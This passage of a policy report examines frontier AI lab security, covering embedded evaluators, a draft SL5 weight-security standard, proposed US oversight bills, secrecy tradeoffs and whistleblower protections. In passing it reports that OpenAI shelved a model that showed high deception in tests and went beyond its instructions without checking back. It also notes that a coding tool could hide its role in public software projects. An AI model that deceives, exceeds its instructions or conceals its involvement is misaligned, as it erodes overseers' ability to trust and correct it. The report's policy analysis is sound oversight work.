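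These arrangements expanded in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

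Neither programme appears to audit how well the lab protects its weights. The four organisations specialise in how AI models behave and work internally, not in breaking into networks. Their work overlaps with security when they test whether a lab could catch an AI agent misusing its access. An embedded evaluator might also notice that too many employees can reach the weights. To find out whether a skilled intruder could steal the weights, a lab would have to let professional hackers try, and let someone independent report how far they got.

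### A draft standard for SL5

Auditors would also need a detailed standard to test against. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of one for RAND's highest security level. The task force behind it includes security engineers from frontier labs. Acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

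The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is therefore starting with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for buildings and chips. It intends SL5 mainly for labs close to automating AI research, where spies would have the most to gain.

In the draft's design, a lab does its research on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, it keeps the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only approved and signed software can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Anyone who needs to send more than the limit allows must carry it on an encrypted drive.

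The draft protects models' weights, inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. Training code would clearly qualify, but a harness like Claude Code probably would not, because measurements so far suggest that it adds little to what a model can do.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand attacks by a leading state. They also point out that current AI chips lack some of the protections they want, and that chipmakers would need years to add them.

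The draft borrows many of its building requirements from the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. Under those rules, a government official decides whether a room meets the standard, but the draft gives that decision to the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager. This may be practical for a first version, but it means a lab could declare its own buildings compliant without an outside check.

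### Proposals for government oversight

The US government has begun work on its own standards. In August 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, with basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Labs don't have to follow this guidance.

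In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed binding rules that would require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks and publish the findings. A government agency would supervise the developers and could take action against them. Anthropic also plans to publish, by December 15, a proposal on how governments could support evaluators who work inside labs.

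Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

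The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to making labs' security checkable because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could inspect a lab's defences without publishing them, and some might have the clearances needed to compare those defences with what foreign intelligence services can do. But they would need security expertise and explicit authority to examine how the lab protects its weights. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin in mid-2028, more than a year after the earliest date Anthropic thinks its models could automate AI research.

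## What stricter secrecy costs

Security measures that keep secrets from thieves can also keep information about unreleased models from the public, regulators and researchers. Most people currently learn about these models from what a company publishes, what its staff say, and what gets out by accident. Government evaluators inside the labs could learn about risks without revealing anything to thieves, but no US law puts them there yet.

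### What people learned because something got out

The public learned about the model's hacking abilities from the leaked Mythos draft twelve days before the launch. Security teams could have used the time to install overdue updates and plan for more attacks. But the draft didn't list any software flaws to fix, and Anthropic had written it for publication, so the public gained only a little time.

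The Claude Code source also contained information that Anthropic might never have published. Internal comments gave error rates for two versions of Capybara, and users learned that the tool apparently logged their frustration and could hide its role in public software projects. This information helps people decide how much to trust the product, though the error rates don't show how the finished model performed.

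More important news came from a newspaper report rather than an accidental leak. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Jain also spoke to the Journal, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the decision if no newspaper had been about to report it.

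California's SB 53 would probably not force a developer to tell the public about deception it found while testing an unreleased model. Developers must publish a safety report before they deploy a new model, so a model that is never deployed doesn't need one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law treats some deception by a model as a reportable incident, but not when it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Large developers also send quarterly summaries of their risk assessments to state officials, but not to the public.

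An employee who decides to warn people can choose what to reveal and whom to tell, whereas an accidental leak can expose entire files to everyone. The Claude Code leak exposed the whole program, including a handful of facts that mattered to the public. An employee could have emailed just those facts to a regulator. Insiders can also be mistaken, hold a grudge or reveal too much. But a lab can try to prevent every accident and still make it safe for its staff to raise concerns.

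### Which secrets are worth keeping

When deciding what to keep secret, a lab can ask whether the information would help someone steal or copy a model, and whether it would help outsiders judge the risk.

| | Helps outsiders judge risk | Doesn't help outsiders judge risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps someone steal or copy a model** | A list of unfixed weaknesses in how a lab guards its weights | A working key to an unreleased model |
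| **Doesn't help anyone steal or copy a model** | The finding that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive in tests | Unused logos in Anthropic's publishing system |

A lab should clearly lock up the key and publish the test result, and the logos hardly matter. It is harder to decide how to handle information that helps both thieves and overseers.

Whether a security disclosure would help a thief sometimes depends on its level of detail. In August, Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states. This is important for the public to know but would be of very little use to a thief. The caveats that Anthropic redacted from its list of security controls would be much more useful to a thief, so it was reasonable to hide them.

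Statements about a model's abilities are another hard case. Anthropic's description of Mythos gave governments a reason to prepare, but spies could also learn from it which lab to target. In the race models, such news can make rivals either more or less careful. Keeping an ability secret works only until the model is on sale, when customers will discover it.

It can be especially hard to decide whether to keep safety methods secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that RLHF improves a model's alignment as well as its usability. A lab that kept such a method secret would hold back its rivals, but their models would also be harder to control. The researchers take no position on which insights labs should share, and they say it is highly contested whether spreading broad improvements is good for society.

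The two questions also don't cover harm unrelated to model theft. In spring 2026, for example, some of the most sensitive information produced with Mythos concerned flaws in other companies' software.

### The confidentiality terms in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, began with roughly 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the time Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June.

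Representative Gottheimer, who had earlier written to Anthropic about the source code leak, objected that partners had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling other organisations what they found. His letter, published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), gives the example of a large hospital or utility that uses similar software to smaller ones. The agreement kept the larger organisation from warning the smaller ones, which had no access to Mythos.

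Some secrecy was sensible, because publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to attackers. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and give it time to prepare a fix. But the terms Gottheimer described also ruled out privately warning another likely victim.

Anthropic gave a different account. According to Techzine, a spokesperson told reporters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for confidentiality themselves because they did not want to become targets. Both accounts could be accurate if partners wanted to keep their own weaknesses quiet and ended up with agreements that also stopped them from helping others.

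According to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), Anthropic said on May 18 that partners could share what they learned with security teams at other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow the usual standards for disclosing flaws responsibly.

The restrictions had lasted almost six weeks. Gottheimer's letter doesn't name anyone they harmed, so the extent of any harm is unknown. But Anthropic's own warnings about AI hacking made any delay in telling people harder to justify.

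### What strict secrecy asks of staff

The Glasswing terms covered one programme, but a lab that wants to protect its research methods has to restrict its own staff every day. The table shows how Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five security levels for insights would affect those staff.

| Level | Who can see sensitive research | What else staff have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee who can log in | Ordinary measures, such as multifactor authentication |
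| 2 | Teams that need it, as judged by managers | Security training and formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Named people in formal compartments with codewords | Background screening, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and no personal devices for research |
| 4 | As at level 3, but with two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Reviews of papers and social media, travel approval, disclosure of risky relationships, and searches on leaving secure areas |
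| 5 | For the most sensitive work, cleared people who belong to only one compartment | No remote work, tighter travel limits, and possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden. Staff would notice the constraints at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, only people cleared by one country, such as the United States, could see the most sensitive insights. A lab with many foreign researchers would have to move them off some of its most important work.

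The experts who advised on the levels mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular organisation's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption such measures would cause. Experts from intelligence also tended to consider soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

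This panel was better qualified to judge the threat than the effect of stricter secrecy on research. Only one of its 20 members had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The panel also did not measure how much research a lab would lose. Anthropic has begun to measure how much extreme security slows its own work, and the results should eventually be better evidence than opinion.

A lab can avoid much of this burden by protecting its weights more strictly than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. Its researchers could still publish, travel and talk to colleagues fairly freely, but a foreign intelligence agency would find it much easier to learn their methods.

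### How compartments can hide unsafe work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the summary leaves out the techniques and goes through a monitored channel. The system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before.

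By level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see the technical content. Two researchers on the other team write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical storage device.

This protects the recipe well and still gives Chen the answer she needs. But if she suspected that the recipe made models deceptive, the team whose work she doubted would write the summary, and she couldn't read the recipe to see what they had left out. Checking several teams' work for the same problem might also make her look like a spy, because the monitoring flags people who request access to many compartments.

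Compartments also reduce the chance that someone notices a problem by accident, for example while reading a colleague's results. If fewer people can see the evidence, the lab depends more on those few to speak up. Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, though, as the warning that OpenAI missed in May showed.

A lab could give a safety team access to every compartment, but its members would then know more of the lab's secrets than almost anyone else, which would make them valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service. Level 5 also forbids anyone from having access to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. The lab could instead assign a safety researcher to each compartment, but none of them would see problems that arise only when work from different compartments is combined.

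RAND's level 2 measures include whistleblower protection as a defence against insider threats. Colleagues are often the first to see someone copying files or ignoring the rules, and they are more likely to report it if they don't fear for their jobs. A trusted reporting channel also gives a worried employee an alternative to taking documents to a journalist.

However, the measure covers "security concerns (including insider abuses)" and doesn't mention dangerous models. A lab could meet it and still punish someone who warned that a model was unsafe. Some level 4 measures could also discourage such warnings. For example, surveillance of staff communications might reveal who had contacted a regulator.

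### Legal protection for people who warn

In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also complained that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

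The United States still has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. The table compares the main laws that might apply with the proposal Sayidali and colleagues consider strongest.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Government employees | Includes substantial and specific dangers to the public |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies | Securities or shareholder fraud and breaches of financial regulators' rules |
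| California's labour code and SB 53 | Employees, but not contractors | Violations of law, and catastrophic risks if their job involves managing serious incidents |
| New York's labour law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law and significant dangers, even to one person |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI workers | Violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |

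Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, which doesn't help an employee whose concern is unrelated to a company's finances or duties to shareholders.

SB 53's most useful protection may be for employees who report that their company has lied. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and any employee can report a violation to the state attorney general. Outsiders can rarely check these statements, so the law gives employees who know the truth a lawful way to correct them.

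The protection for warnings about danger is much narrower. It covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will stay quiet because these harms are so hard to estimate in advance. The law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not those that a person directs, however large, so it leaves out much of what made Mythos worrying.

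A state panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. After late bargaining with industry, the final law, SB 53, made protection harder to get, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It left out contractors, who often see problems first. Most of the contractors who used Claude without its biology filters would probably have had no protection under the law if they had reported the missing filters.

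The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, as Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out. It would therefore not protect an employee who reports concerns about a legal military use of a model.

California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee can win damages, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But SB 53 protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who gave a reporter the test results for a shelved model couldn't rely on it.

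Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment, which covers contractors, was still pending in August. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to show why the amendment might matter. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government agency.

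### Informing overseers without informing thieves

Confidential reports let regulators learn about a weakness without making it public, which avoids the main problem with leaks. But LawAI warns that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. It adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law. Both would also need AI specialists to understand what they receive. An agency that collected details of every lab's weaknesses would need strong security, because it would be an attractive target for spies.

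Redacted public reports let more people look for mistakes and let outsiders compare what a lab says from year to year. But the lab chooses what to remove and might hide something merely because it is embarrassing. A reviewer who can read the full text, such as an embedded evaluator, can check for this. Labs could also publish weaknesses after fixing them, as software companies do with security flaws, though some weaknesses may take years to fix.

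Both kinds of report depend on the company knowing about a problem and being willing to write it down. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month and its board every quarter.

Strict secrecy can make it harder for employees to raise concerns anonymously. If only five people know about a project, managers may easily guess which of them complained. At level 4, each copy of a critical document carries a hidden mark that identifies who received it, so employees who attach their copy to a complaint as evidence could identify themselves.
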